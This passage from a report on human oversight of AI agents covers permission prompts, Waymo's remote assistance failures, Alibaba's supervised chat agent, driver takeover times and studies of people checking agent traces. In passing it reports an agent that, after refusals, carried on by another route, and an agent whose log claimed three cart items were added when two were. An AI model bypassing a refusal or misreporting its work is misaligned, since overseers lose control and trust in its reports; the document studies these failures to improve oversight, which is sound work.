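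Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent's user must authorise actions in a plan already under way. This reply is only partly convincing, because experienced Claude Code users do seem to have adapted by approving less and interrupting more. Others object that better explanations will solve the problem, but Mitchell and colleagues respond that people seldom read explanations closely and may trust a system more just because it offers one. They also say that the argument that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

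Like Anthropic, Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks and firm limits on what an agent may do alone. But they would automate only the checks that need no judgement, while Anthropic also uses a classifier to judge whether the user has consented. They also want the operator to remain able to catch a serious mistake, which auto mode does nothing to ensure.

Proposed remedies such as pauses, probing questions and rotating reviewers are largely untested on AI agents. Nobody knows whether pauses and probing questions would raise the refusal rate from 13.6% to 30% or to 90%. A freelance developer also has no colleague to rotate with, and few people would tolerate a probing question before each of a hundred commands. The more demanding prompts are therefore practical only if something else has already removed most of the routine ones.

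### A permission prompt worth reading

Suppose the user has said "clean up the PR" and the agent wants to overwrite the shared branch. An ordinary prompt might show only the command "git push --force" and two buttons. A more useful one would be:

> "This would replace the shared branch with my version and remove two commits that Priya added this morning. I have not saved a copy of them. You asked me to 'clean up the PR', and I'm not sure that covers this. I could instead keep Priya's commits and add my changes on top. If you refuse, I will not try to remove them another way."

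The prompt describes the effect rather than the command, and it asks about consent, which the user can judge better than the classifier. Ordinary code should supply the number of commits and their author, as in the customer-records example. The prompt's last sentence addresses a problem described by one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees, who had refused several requests before the agent stopped asking and carried on another way. A user needs to be able to refuse the whole approach as well as a single command.

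Wu and colleagues also recommend showing what an action will change, but they leave open whether this improves decisions or only makes people more confident. Researchers could find out by repeating Anthropic's experiment with developers on their own projects and a harmless imitation of a dangerous command. They could randomly assign people to see either the raw command or a prompt that also shows what it will change, after 5 or 50 earlier prompts. They should also count how often people refuse safe commands, because a prompt that scared people into refusing everything would otherwise look like a success.

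## Waymo's questions to remote assistants: wording, queues and missing answers

A driverless taxi that stops to ask a question may be blocking a street, while a coding agent can usually wait for an answer without getting in anyone's way. The person answering the taxi's question sees the street only through the car's cameras. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In Austin, one of its cars acted on a wrong answer. In San Francisco, so many of its cars asked questions at once that some answers came too late.

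### How a car asks for help

When it is unclear what a car should do, its driving software can send a question, with live camera views, to a *remote assistant*. The assistant gives information or suggests a path, and the software decides how to drive. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares these assistants with the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, was one of seven companies that Senator Edward Markey questioned about the practice in February 2026. Tesla, another of the seven, also lets its staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

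According to Waymo's reply to Markey, its software sends a request when a situation is ambiguous, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed. The request goes to an available assistant with the right training, who answers and then waits for the next one, probably from a different car. Waymo says an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the car stays in control while it waits and resolves most of its questions before an answer arrives.

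Nobody watches a particular car continuously, so the assistant doesn't know what happened before the question. The control-room operators Bainbridge described came in early to learn this, but a remote assistant has only seconds. Some companies, including Motional and Zoox, help by showing the assistant what the car plans to do. Motional's assistants can approve the plan or replace it.

### The school bus in Austin

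*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives a preliminary account of the Austin event. Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on a street with no central divider. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended its two stop arms, the signs that swing out from the side of a bus. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, and three other cars then passed the bus.

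The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus, and then an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car and then the car behind it drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, but there was no crash.

The preliminary report doesn't give a cause. Waymo had already recalled its software in December 2025 over similar incidents. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes them to a defect in which a car stopped for a school bus, wrongly judged that it was in the way, and drove on. But Waymo had finished installing the fix by 17 November, almost two months before the Austin event.

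On 6 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened a new investigation into Waymo. Most of the reported incidents had occurred after the fix, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026), and the regulator is asking why they continued. Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). Until the investigators publish their findings, the wording of the question is only a possible contributor to the incidents.

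### What "No" could mean

The question covers both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. "Yes" confirms both, but "No" could mean either that it isn't a school bus or that its signals are off. The car can't determine which fact the remote assistant disputes, so it can't check that fact against its own cameras.

Combining the facts also makes a dangerous mistake more likely. If an assistant judges each fact correctly 99% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, they will judge both correctly about 98% of the time, so a real school bus with its signals on has about a 2% chance of getting a false "No" instead of 1%.

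"Active signals" is vague too. A bus has turn signals and hazard lights as well as red lights and stop arms, and a flashing light is dark for part of each cycle. Asking separately about the red lights and the stop arms would tell the assistant where to look.

The question also leaves out what the car will do next. The assistant is asked only for a fact, but answering "No" lets the car drive past the bus. Suppose passing a bus while children are boarding is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly. The car should then go only if the chance that the signals are active is below about 0.1%. An assistant who is 95% sure they are off could honestly answer "No", even though the car should wait.

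Finally, the question includes none of the car's evidence. If the software had detected a stop arm, telling the assistant might have prompted a second look. Without that prompt, an assistant glancing at the scene could have taken the passing traffic as a sign that the road was open. But assistants who always see the software's conclusion may agree with it without checking, which is called automation bias. The software could avoid this by getting the assistant's answer first and showing its evidence only if the answer conflicts with it.

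The NTSB doesn't describe the assistant's screen, which may have shown more than the question. Time pressure is another possibility, since Waymo judges its assistants on handling time as well as correctness. A clearer question might read:

> "I have stopped for a vehicle that may be a school bus. What can you see? Select all that apply: school bus / flashing red lights / extended stop arm / none of these / I can't tell. I will wait if you select red lights, stop arm or 'I can't tell'. Otherwise I will drive past."

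The car may not need to ask. It could wait until its cameras show that the stop arms have folded in, and ask for help only if that takes unusually long.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they also sometimes sent requests for a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but the spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited for answers on streets that were already congested.

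A city hearing on 2 March 2026 examined the consequences further. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo apologised and said the surge in requests had also delayed answers on its emergency services hotline, which firefighters and police could use to report a car in their way.

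Neither account gives the number of stalled cars that were waiting for an answer. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its cars had blocked traffic, or how many cars it had for each remote assistant. Waymo has confirmed the backlog, but Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggests that other causes may have contributed too, including a loss of wireless communication and cars that rejected every suggestion they received.

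### How a queue grows

Imagine 30 assistants who each take 20 seconds per request. Together they clear 90 requests a minute. If cars send 120 a minute, the backlog grows by 30 every minute and reaches 600 after 20 minutes. A new request then waits nearly 7 minutes. In general:

backlog = (requests per minute − answers per minute) × minutes elapsed

waiting time = backlog / answers per minute

The table compares a few changes, again with invented numbers.

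| Change | Requests to answer per minute | Answers possible per minute | Backlog after 20 minutes | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 90 | 600 | 6 min 40 s |
| Five more assistants | 120 | 105 | 300 | 2 min 51 s |
| Each answer takes 25 seconds | 120 | 72 | 960 | 13 min 20 s |
| 80 of the 120 requests share a cause, and one answer covers four cars | 60 | 90 | None | Little or none |

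Adding five seconds to each answer doubles the wait, which is a drawback of the longer school bus question. A company should therefore save detailed questions for dangerous situations and ask fewer routine ones.

If requests then fall to 60 a minute, the original team still needs another 20 minutes to clear the 600 waiting. Stalled cars can also block other cars, which then need help too. Smith noticed some of Waymo's cars blocking each other and points out that it may be necessary to free certain cars first. Answering requests in order of arrival could waste time on a car that has no room to move. Waymo told the hearing that it had created a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

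Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. By late November the fleet had grown to 4,488, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo plans its staffing using the rate of requests by city, time of day and distance driven, and says that its cars now send fewer requests per mile. A small team can serve a large fleet as long as the cars run into trouble at different times, but a power cut makes them all send requests at once. A company with 200 AI agents would have the same problem if a service they all use went down.

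Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are. If they have too much to do, it calls in more staff, transfers requests to another centre or reduces the number of cars available to passengers. A company whose operators are overloaded could similarly stop its agents from starting new tasks.

### Why transmission delay matters less

Markey's investigation paid particular attention to latency, the time information takes to travel between the car and the assistant. Waymo reported a median of 150 milliseconds each way for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. May Mobility gave 100 to 140 milliseconds and Nuro 200. At Motional, information took 300 milliseconds to reach the assistant and 80 to come back. The worst cases were 333 milliseconds at Zoox and 500 at May Mobility. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

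The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but found no equivalent limit for remote assistance. A car at 30 miles per hour travels about 7 metres in half a second, so a delay that long matters much more to someone steering it than to someone advising a stationary car. The wait of nearly 7 minutes in the queue example is 1,600 times as long as Waymo's 250 milliseconds.

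Markey's office also asks whether high latency gave the Austin assistant outdated information. This is possible, but the assistant was in Michigan and the bus was still stopped with its arms out when the car passed it. A normal delay would probably have made no difference.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants step in. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is a poor guide to how its cars perform, because the cars resolve most requests themselves. That is reasonable, but the share of wrong answers and the longest waits would be informative, and Waymo's reply includes neither. Senator Edward J. Markey's office has announced a bill that would set standards for latency, reporting, and the location and qualifications of assistants. The reporting rules could be the most useful part if they cover wrong answers and waiting times.

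### What the car does while it waits

A good default action depends on where the agent is when it stops. In Austin, the safest default was for the car to stay where it was, but at a dark junction in San Francisco, staying still could block an ambulance.

The fallback should also apply whatever the reason for the missing answer. Waymo and Nuro say that their cars find a safe place to stop if the connection fails. But in a backlog, the assistants can be too busy to answer while the connection still works, and a rule that covers only lost connections wouldn't apply. Under Aurora's broader rule, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if an assistant doesn't respond "for whatever reason".

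Smith argues that the default affects how autonomous a car is. Waymo classifies its system as level 4 on the industry's scale, meaning it can handle failures and reach a safe stop without human help. If a car instead pauses in a live traffic lane in a way a human driver would not, Smith thinks it arguably belongs at level 3, where the system may need a person to take over. By the same reasoning, an agent that locks a company's database and waits for an answer isn't ready to work unattended.

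The default also has to work when many agents use it at once. One car can pull over, but 1,500 may not find enough room. It also helps if the agent asks before waiting becomes harmful. A car could ask as it approaches a junction, and an agent moving data could ask before it locks the database.

### One answer for many requests

During the blackout, many cars probably needed to be told whether to treat the dark signals as four-way stops. Someone who knew about the power cut could have given one answer for the whole area. Waymo has since given its fleet information about regional outages so that cars can cross dark junctions more decisively.

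When cars share an answer, a mistake in it affects all of them. If 400 cars ask separately and assistants are wrong 1% of the time, about four cars will act on a wrong answer. If they share one answer, there is a 1% chance that all 400 will. The average number of cars acting on a wrong answer is the same, but sharing makes it much more likely that hundreds will do so at once.

A car should therefore use a shared answer only at junctions where it applies and ask separately about the others. Police directed traffic by hand at some San Francisco junctions, where a car following the four-way-stop rule could have driven through an officer's signal. Rivers reports that Waymo recalled its whole driverless fleet in November 2026, partly because cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

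The same applies in an office. Suppose an agent receives 200 invoices from one supplier, all with a new bank account number. It should ask one question rather than 200, but if the change is a fraud, one careless "yes" will send all the money to the thief. The agent should state the number of invoices and the total amount in its question, and hold every payment until someone has called the supplier on a phone number already on file.

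### When an answer contradicts the car's sensors

Every company told Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality". Waymo gave the example of a car that waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. Markey's office thinks the Austin event casts doubt on these assurances.

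One possible explanation is that the safety checks mainly look for obstacles. Waymo says its cars reject unsafe *path* suggestions, and the lane beside the bus may have been clear. Passing the bus was still illegal, and a child could have stepped out. The car had also asked because it was unsure, and asking would be pointless if it ignored every answer that conflicted with its own assessment.

The software could instead combine the answer with its own evidence. Say its cameras indicate a 90% chance that the signals are active, and assistants answer wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is:

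(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

That is far above the 0.1% limit in the earlier example, so the car should wait. A second, independent "No" would bring the chance down to about 0.4%, which is still too high. Two assistants looking at the same blurred picture might make the same mistake, so the second answer would lower the chance by less than this. If the initial chance from the cameras had been only 2%, a single "No" would reduce it to about 0.04%, and the car could go. These results depend on how accurately the software estimates its own uncertainty.

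Each time the car challenges an answer, it adds another request to the queue, and a car that rejects every suggestion never moves. Challenging an answer makes most sense when waiting does little harm and a mistake would be serious. The car can simply accept "wait", but it should question "go" if it has specific evidence against it. The challenge should include that evidence, for example, "You answered that the stop arm is not out. This picture from two seconds ago shows it out. Should I wait?"

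An office agent could do the same. If an operator says nobody uses a database table, but the log shows the payroll program read it this morning, the agent should point this out before deleting anything. The disagreement is a reason to hold off, but it doesn't entitle the agent to carry out its own plan.

### The format proposed in CHAP

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, the draft standard from June 2026, calls a short question with fixed options, a deadline and a default a "whisper". For the school bus, a whisper could offer the options in the clearer question above and have the car stay where it is if the assistant doesn't reply within 20 seconds.

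CHAP also distinguishes a deliberate refusal to decide from silence or a timeout. An assistant who selects "I can't tell" may need a better picture, while no response may mean that the queue is too long. The protocol logs these events, so a company could count how often each occurs. Its rules for group decisions include unanimous approval, so a company could require two assistants to agree before a car passes a school bus.

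A whisper can still contain a badly worded question, such as the one from Austin. A deadline would stop a car from waiting 7 minutes, but it wouldn't combine 400 copies of the same request. The protocol explicitly offers no protection against a person who approves something without reading it. Its developers have tested whether different software can exchange these messages, but those tests don't show whether people give better answers.

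### Testing questions on recorded events

Waymo already trains its assistants with recordings of real events, so it could use those recordings to test wording. It could randomly show assistants either the combined question or the separate options, then compare how often they wrongly let the car go and how long they take to answer. Some recordings should show buses with their signals off, to catch assistants who always tell the car to wait.

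The company could also rehearse a blackout by replaying hundreds of requests at once. It should measure the slowest answers as well as the average, because the average can be a few seconds even when some waits last several minutes. It should also check where each simulated car stops to wait, since a delay at the kerb does much less harm than one in front of a fire station.

Answers also need checking before a company uses them for training. Motional says that path plans reviewed by its assistants can become training data, which should reduce the need for help over time. If a company trained its software on the Austin answer without checking it, the software would learn that a bus with its stop arms out has no active signals. The Austin bus's own cameras had recorded that its signals were active.

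## Takeovers in customer service and automated cars: when to bring in the human

Waymo's remote assistants answer a question, and the car still does the driving. In a takeover, the operator has to finish the task and fix whatever went wrong before they arrived. They may not be able to fix much if the agent hands over too late, but handing over too early takes up their time with problems the agent could have solved.

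### Alibaba's experiment with supervised chats

In August 2024 Alibaba tested a customer-service agent on Taobao, its main online marketplace. Wang, Zhu and colleagues analysed 680,676 chats by 647 workers in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026). Alibaba randomly chose 302 of the workers to supervise the agent, while the other 345 worked without it. The agent could handle only standard issues, often about payments, and these made up less than a tenth of all chats. The supervising workers dealt with their other customers themselves. Workers typically had about three chats open at once.

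On the standard issues, the agent shortened the average chat by about 17%, but customer ratings fell by 0.41 on a five-point scale. Ratings rose by 0.09 for the other chats handled by the supervising workers, perhaps because the workers switched away from those customers less often.

A worker could take over a chat from the agent in three ways. One monitoring program checked for requests beyond the agent's abilities, for example when a customer changed the subject (a technical escalation). Another checked for language that suggested frustration or doubt about the service (an emotional escalation). Workers could also watch the chats on a dedicated screen and step in when they expected trouble.

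The researchers matched 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar ones that workers in the other group had handled from start to finish. The table shows how the agent's chats differed from these human-only chats.

| Type of chat | Number | Duration | Customers who came back within 7 days | Rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 4,879 | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
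| Emotional escalation | 954 | +40.8% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Takeover chosen by the worker | 1,362 | +9.5% | −3.2 points, possibly chance | −0.524 |
| No takeover | 3,874 | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.858 |

The durations come from a statistical model that uses logarithms, so its results, read directly as percentages, are accurate only for small changes. The exact changes in duration are +21%, +50%, +10% and −48%.

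Workers could therefore rescue the technical cases. These customers lost some time but were as satisfied as customers who had dealt with a person throughout. After an emotional escalation, the chat took even longer and still went worse.

### Why late takeovers might fail

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to timing. Emotional escalations tended to come late in a chat, after the customer's frustration had built up, whereas the other takeovers came much earlier. The researchers suggest that workers saw the late cases as hopeless and made less effort. They compare this to *learned helplessness*, the theory that people stop trying when they believe nothing they do will help.

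The workers' messages partly support this account. Workers averaged 8.9 messages after an emotional escalation, compared with 10.0 after a technical one and 9.9 when they had chosen to take over. A language model rated their messages as proactive, for instance because they followed up without being asked, in 44% of the emotional cases and 58% of the technical ones. In the emotional cases, workers also scored lower on seeking information (1.47 against 1.57 on a three-point scale) and offering solutions (1.71 against 1.86), but showed about as much empathy as in the other cases.

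These differences are fairly small, and two other measures of effort are weaker evidence than they look. Workers accounted for 43% of the exchanges in emotional cases and 65% in technical ones, but part of this gap reflects how many exchanges the agent handled before the worker took over. Five exchanges by a worker make up 63% of the total if the agent handled three first, but 42% if it handled seven. Workers also took 21 seconds to reply instead of 20, a difference within the margin of error.

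### How well the explanation holds up

Alibaba randomised which workers had the agent, but not which chats led to a takeover or when. The experiment therefore gives good evidence about the effect of introducing the agent, but much weaker evidence about the effect of late takeovers.

The matching only partly solves this problem. It accounts for the issue, the customer's history, the worker's record, and the sentiment and urgency of the customer's first message, but not for anger that develops later. A customer who became furious with the agent may be matched with one who stayed calm, and furious customers may be hard to satisfy no matter when a person steps in. For example, a customer whose refund the rules don't allow might get angry with anyone, and the worker may send fewer messages because there is little left to say.

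A fairer comparison would use human-only chats in which the customer became equally frustrated. It would still leave out part of the AI agent's effect, because a human worker might have prevented some of the frustration.

The ratings for chats without a takeover also complicate the explanation, because they fell by 0.858, almost as much as after an emotional escalation. Yet these customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem. Wang and colleagues think they probably disliked how the agent communicated. If so, the same dislike may explain much of the 0.928 fall after emotional escalations, and the increase in repeat contacts is better evidence that something went wrong in those cases.

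Takeovers that workers chose themselves had better results, but workers may have picked the chats they thought they could save. The ratings are also uncertain because only about 17% of customers left one, which gives 446 ratings in the comparison for emotional escalations and 418 in the one for chosen takeovers. Ratings fell in both comparisons, and a rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that the difference between the two falls could be due to chance.

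Pay may matter too. Workers received a quality bonus for their other chats, but for the standard issues Alibaba paid them only by the number of chats, so they had little financial reason to spend ten minutes calming someone down. The same rule applied to technical escalations, so pay alone can't explain why the emotional ones went worse. It may still have made workers more willing to give up on difficult customers, and a company that wants them to rescue such chats should probably pay them for doing it well.

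Alibaba could test the timing. Whenever the software detects mild annoyance, it could randomly either call the worker at once or let the agent continue until the usual threshold. The comparison should include customers the agent would have calmed by itself, because early takeovers use workers' time on them too.

Suppose 100 customers show mild annoyance and the agent would calm 70 of them. If workers take over all 100 chats immediately and spend five minutes on each, they need 500 minutes. If they wait for the other 30 customers to become angry and spend seven and a half minutes on each, they need 225. If the early takeovers leave 15 more customers satisfied, workers spend about 18 extra minutes for each of those 15. That may be worthwhile for a lost payment but not for an expired coupon.

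### What the worker needs to know on arrival

A worker who takes over a chat later has more to read. Wang and colleagues describe a screen for monitoring chats but no summary for the worker who takes one over. In an example chat from their appendix, a customer who had paid 653 received a refund of only 598. The agent replied that there was no issue with the refund. After the takeover, the worker asked the customer to confirm the order number, found that the refund had left out a service fee, and returned the rest.

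The agent could have saved the worker some of this effort with a short message:

> "The customer paid 653 and got back 598. I told them the refund was complete, but I did not explain the missing 55, and they have now asked about it three times. Their order and a screenshot of the refund are open on your screen. I have not checked whether the refund included every fee."

The message shows that the agent's answer was inadequate, so the worker knows not to repeat it. It also gives the worker a reason to think the chat can still be saved. If workers do make less effort because a case looks hopeless, this information could help even when the takeover comes late, though nobody has tested this.

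### How long drivers need to take back control

Studies of automated cars provide more direct evidence on how much time people need. Some automated cars let the driver read or watch a film and then ask them to take over when the system reaches its limits. Researchers measure the *take-over time*, which runs from the request, or from the event that requires action, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

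*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all of them in driving simulators. The average take-over time across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Holding a device such as a phone added about 1.3 seconds. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over, which suggests that practice helps. In a few studies, drivers took over about 1.4 seconds faster when the request included a sound or vibration than when it was purely visual.

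Drivers also took longer when they had more time available. Zhang and colleagues explain that people with time to spare may check their mirrors or adjust their position before they take control. A fast response can therefore be a sign of danger rather than good design. Similarly, operators who start answering an agent more quickly may have become more skilled or may be checking less.

A short average takeover time doesn't guarantee safety either, because crashes depend on the slowest drivers. Someone who has fallen asleep may take far longer than 2.72 seconds, and studies often leave out people who never respond. University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that 26 drivers in an experiment with no emergency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over. Designers who allow only enough time for the average driver would leave many of these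 people without enough.

### Touching the wheel and understanding the road

A driver can have both hands on the wheel and still not know what is happening around the car. In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath separately measured the steps of taking back control in a simulator with 60 people, some of whom read or played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove itself. The table shows how long it took for 90% of highly distracted drivers to complete each step.

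| Step | Time after the request |
|---|---|
| First look at the road | 3 to 4 seconds |
| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6 to 7 seconds |
| Automated system switched off | 7 to 8 seconds |
| First look at the mirror and speedometer | 12 to 15 seconds |

Drivers generally switched the system off several seconds before they had checked their speed and the traffic behind them. At the simulator's speed of 120 km/h, a car travels more than 130 metres in four seconds. A glance at a mirror is only a rough sign of understanding, and other measures give different figures. Lu, Happee and de Winter, for example, cite research in which visually distracted drivers needed about 7 seconds to regain awareness of the situation.

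More recent simulator results show the same gap. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) analysed 87 people who watched films, read, played games or pretended to eat popcorn before a takeover. British rules for the first approved system of this kind allow drivers 10 seconds to take over. Average times were between 3 and 5 seconds, but one person who had been reading a magazine took 24.4 seconds.

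Many of the quick takeovers were poor. Drivers rarely checked their mirrors, and some kept watching a film or playing a game while driving. At the two test sites, 10% and 17% of participants failed to adjust their speed to the roadworks or traffic. The car's display showed only an instruction to take control of the vehicle, and some drivers looked at it as if searching for more information. The study recommends that the display explain the reason for the request.

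The two sites also transferred control differently. In London, touching the wheel or a pedal was enough, and only 12% of people who had been playing a game on a handheld phone fully stopped playing and put the phone away. In Loughborough, drivers had to say "Ready to drive" before a researcher gave them control, and 83% put the phone away. Only 24 of the participants were in Loughborough and the simulators differed, so the phrase may not explain the difference. Still, requiring a spoken confirmation is easy to try and resembles the explicit handovers in control rooms.

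### What happens on real roads

Simulator studies usually begin with the car asking the driver to take over, but on real roads drivers often take over because they don't like what the car is doing. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) draws on 16,446 clips from 364 drivers using systems that steer and control the speed while the driver watches the road. It analyses 6,206 takeovers in detail, excluding those where the driver took over only to turn, change lanes or stop at a light.

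In 65.6% of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they started before the system switched off. These takeovers resemble the ones that Alibaba's workers chose, because in both cases someone who was already watching decided to step in.

The danger often continued to grow after the takeover. Wang and Zhou looked at 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of them, the time to collision, meaning how long the car would take to hit the other vehicle if neither changed speed, fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

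The gap was already closing and brakes take time to work, so the takeovers didn't necessarily cause the danger. Either way, a system shouldn't treat its job as finished once a person has control. An agent that hands over a failing website should keep reporting new errors and keep its temporary fix running until the engineer replaces it.

Drivers' takeover times don't apply to office work, because a driver can see most of what matters through the windscreen, while someone who takes over a database transfer may have to read for ten minutes. But in both cases, people can probably respond before they understand the situation. A company that measures how quickly operators click "take over" is measuring only the response, like timing how quickly drivers put their hands on the wheel.

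### Interrupting people at natural breaks

An agent's operator is often doing work that suffers from an interruption, unlike a driver watching a film in an automated car. Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, divided several computer tasks into steps and predicted the mental workload at each boundary between steps. They then interrupted people at the boundaries with the lowest predicted workload, at those with the highest, and at random moments. People interrupted at the lowest-workload boundaries consistently returned to their task faster and were less annoyed.

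Recent studies of coding assistants that offer help unprompted also suggest that timing matters. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) followed 15 professional developers for five days, during which the assistant made 229 suggestions. Developers engaged with 52% of the suggestions made at a natural break, such as after saving a finished set of changes. They dismissed 62% of those made in the middle of a task, such as just after declining an edit. Timing may not explain all of this, because someone who has just rejected one suggestion has a reason to be sceptical of the next.

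Not every boundary between tasks is a good moment to interrupt. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), programmers engaged with 53% of an assistant's 398 interventions, ignored or missed 35% and found 12% disruptive. Interventions at task boundaries generally worked best, but messages sent each time a programmer completed a block of code came too often, and programmers ignored about half of them. The assistant also wrongly treated a new comment or a selected piece of code as a sign that the programmer wanted help.

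These experiments measured annoyance, lost time and willingness to engage. They give little evidence on whether people make better decisions at a natural break, which matters more when the agent is asking permission to delete something. Most of the interruptions could have waited or gone unanswered without harm. An urgent problem can't wait for the operator to finish a task, so the agent needs to determine how much time it has.

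### Choosing the moment

The agent can work backwards from the point at which the harm begins:

latest moment to ask = moment the harm begins − waiting time − time the operator needs

The waiting time includes any queue, which can grow suddenly, as it did for Waymo's remote assistants. The time the operator needs includes time to understand the problem and carry out the decision. For both, the agent should use a figure that covers nearly all operators.

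Suppose that at 14:00 an agent preparing a company's payroll finds 40 employees with suspicious tax codes. The payroll manager is interviewing someone until 15:00, and there is no queue. Checking and correcting the codes takes up to 45 minutes. The right time to ask the manager depends on when the bank collects the payments.

| Bank collects at | Latest moment to ask | What the agent should do at 14:00 |
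|---|---|---|
| 17:00 | 16:15 | Wait until the interview ends |
| 15:30 | 14:45 | Interrupt now, since no break comes in time |
| 14:20 | 13:35, already past | Hold the 40 payments, then ask |

In the first case, the agent could also send the manager a silent note that it will need 45 minutes of their time before the bank collects the payments. Designers of automated cars have tried similar two-stage warnings, with an early notice followed by a clear request to act. Research reviewed in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that late warnings leave too little time to act and very early ones are easy to ignore. The note should therefore give a time, and the agent should still make a clear request at 15:00.

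In many problems, the harm builds gradually. A customer gets a little angrier with each useless answer, and an agent that keeps trying to repair a program may add a new fault each time. The agent should check whether its last attempt helped. It might hand over after two failed attempts, or when a customer has to repeat a question, rather than wait for openly angry language. The right number of attempts depends on how often the agent recovers by itself and how busy the operators are, so each company would have to find it by experiment.

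To estimate how long operators need to understand a problem, a company could adapt Google's role-play exercises for on-call engineers, with operators taking over at different points. If that time grows sharply after a certain point, the agent should hand over before it. The company should run the test during operators' normal work, because an operator waiting for the exercise will be ready much sooner than one handling three other customers.

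## Experiments on how people check an agent's work

People can approve an agent's work, or take it over, before they understand it. Giving them time to inspect the work helps less than one might hope. In recent experiments, people read an agent's trace, ran tests and studied explanations, but still accepted many wrong results, often confidently.

### What people missed in a full trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. It shows the user the plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had experience with agents.

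In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks to run at the same time. They could edit its plans, take over the browser and try again. Among attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical errors, the result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and 10 of 12 attempts to calculate what a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

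In the failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. Reading the log more carefully wouldn't have helped, because the log was wrong. An agent that asks for permission to pay should therefore show the cart as it appears on the shop's website, not just its own account of what it added.

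The aquarium errors were in the trace, but easy to overlook. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State.

These figures measure the person and the agent together, so they don't show how many errors a careful reader would catch. Some people also knowingly accepted imperfect work. One noticed that the agent had found five of six recipes and decided this was "probably good enough".

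### Flowcharts, citations and checklists

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter layouts. They showed finished tasks to participants and asked them whether each answer was correct. Participants could also reply that they had too little information, which counted as a correct judgement on some tasks.

| Layout | What it shows | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time | Average preference rank (1 is best) |
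|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps, in order | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes | 2.75 |
| Citations | A short justification of the answer, with links to screenshots | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes | 2.17 |
| Requirements and assumptions | A checklist of what the answer must satisfy, and the choices the agent made | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes | 2.08 |

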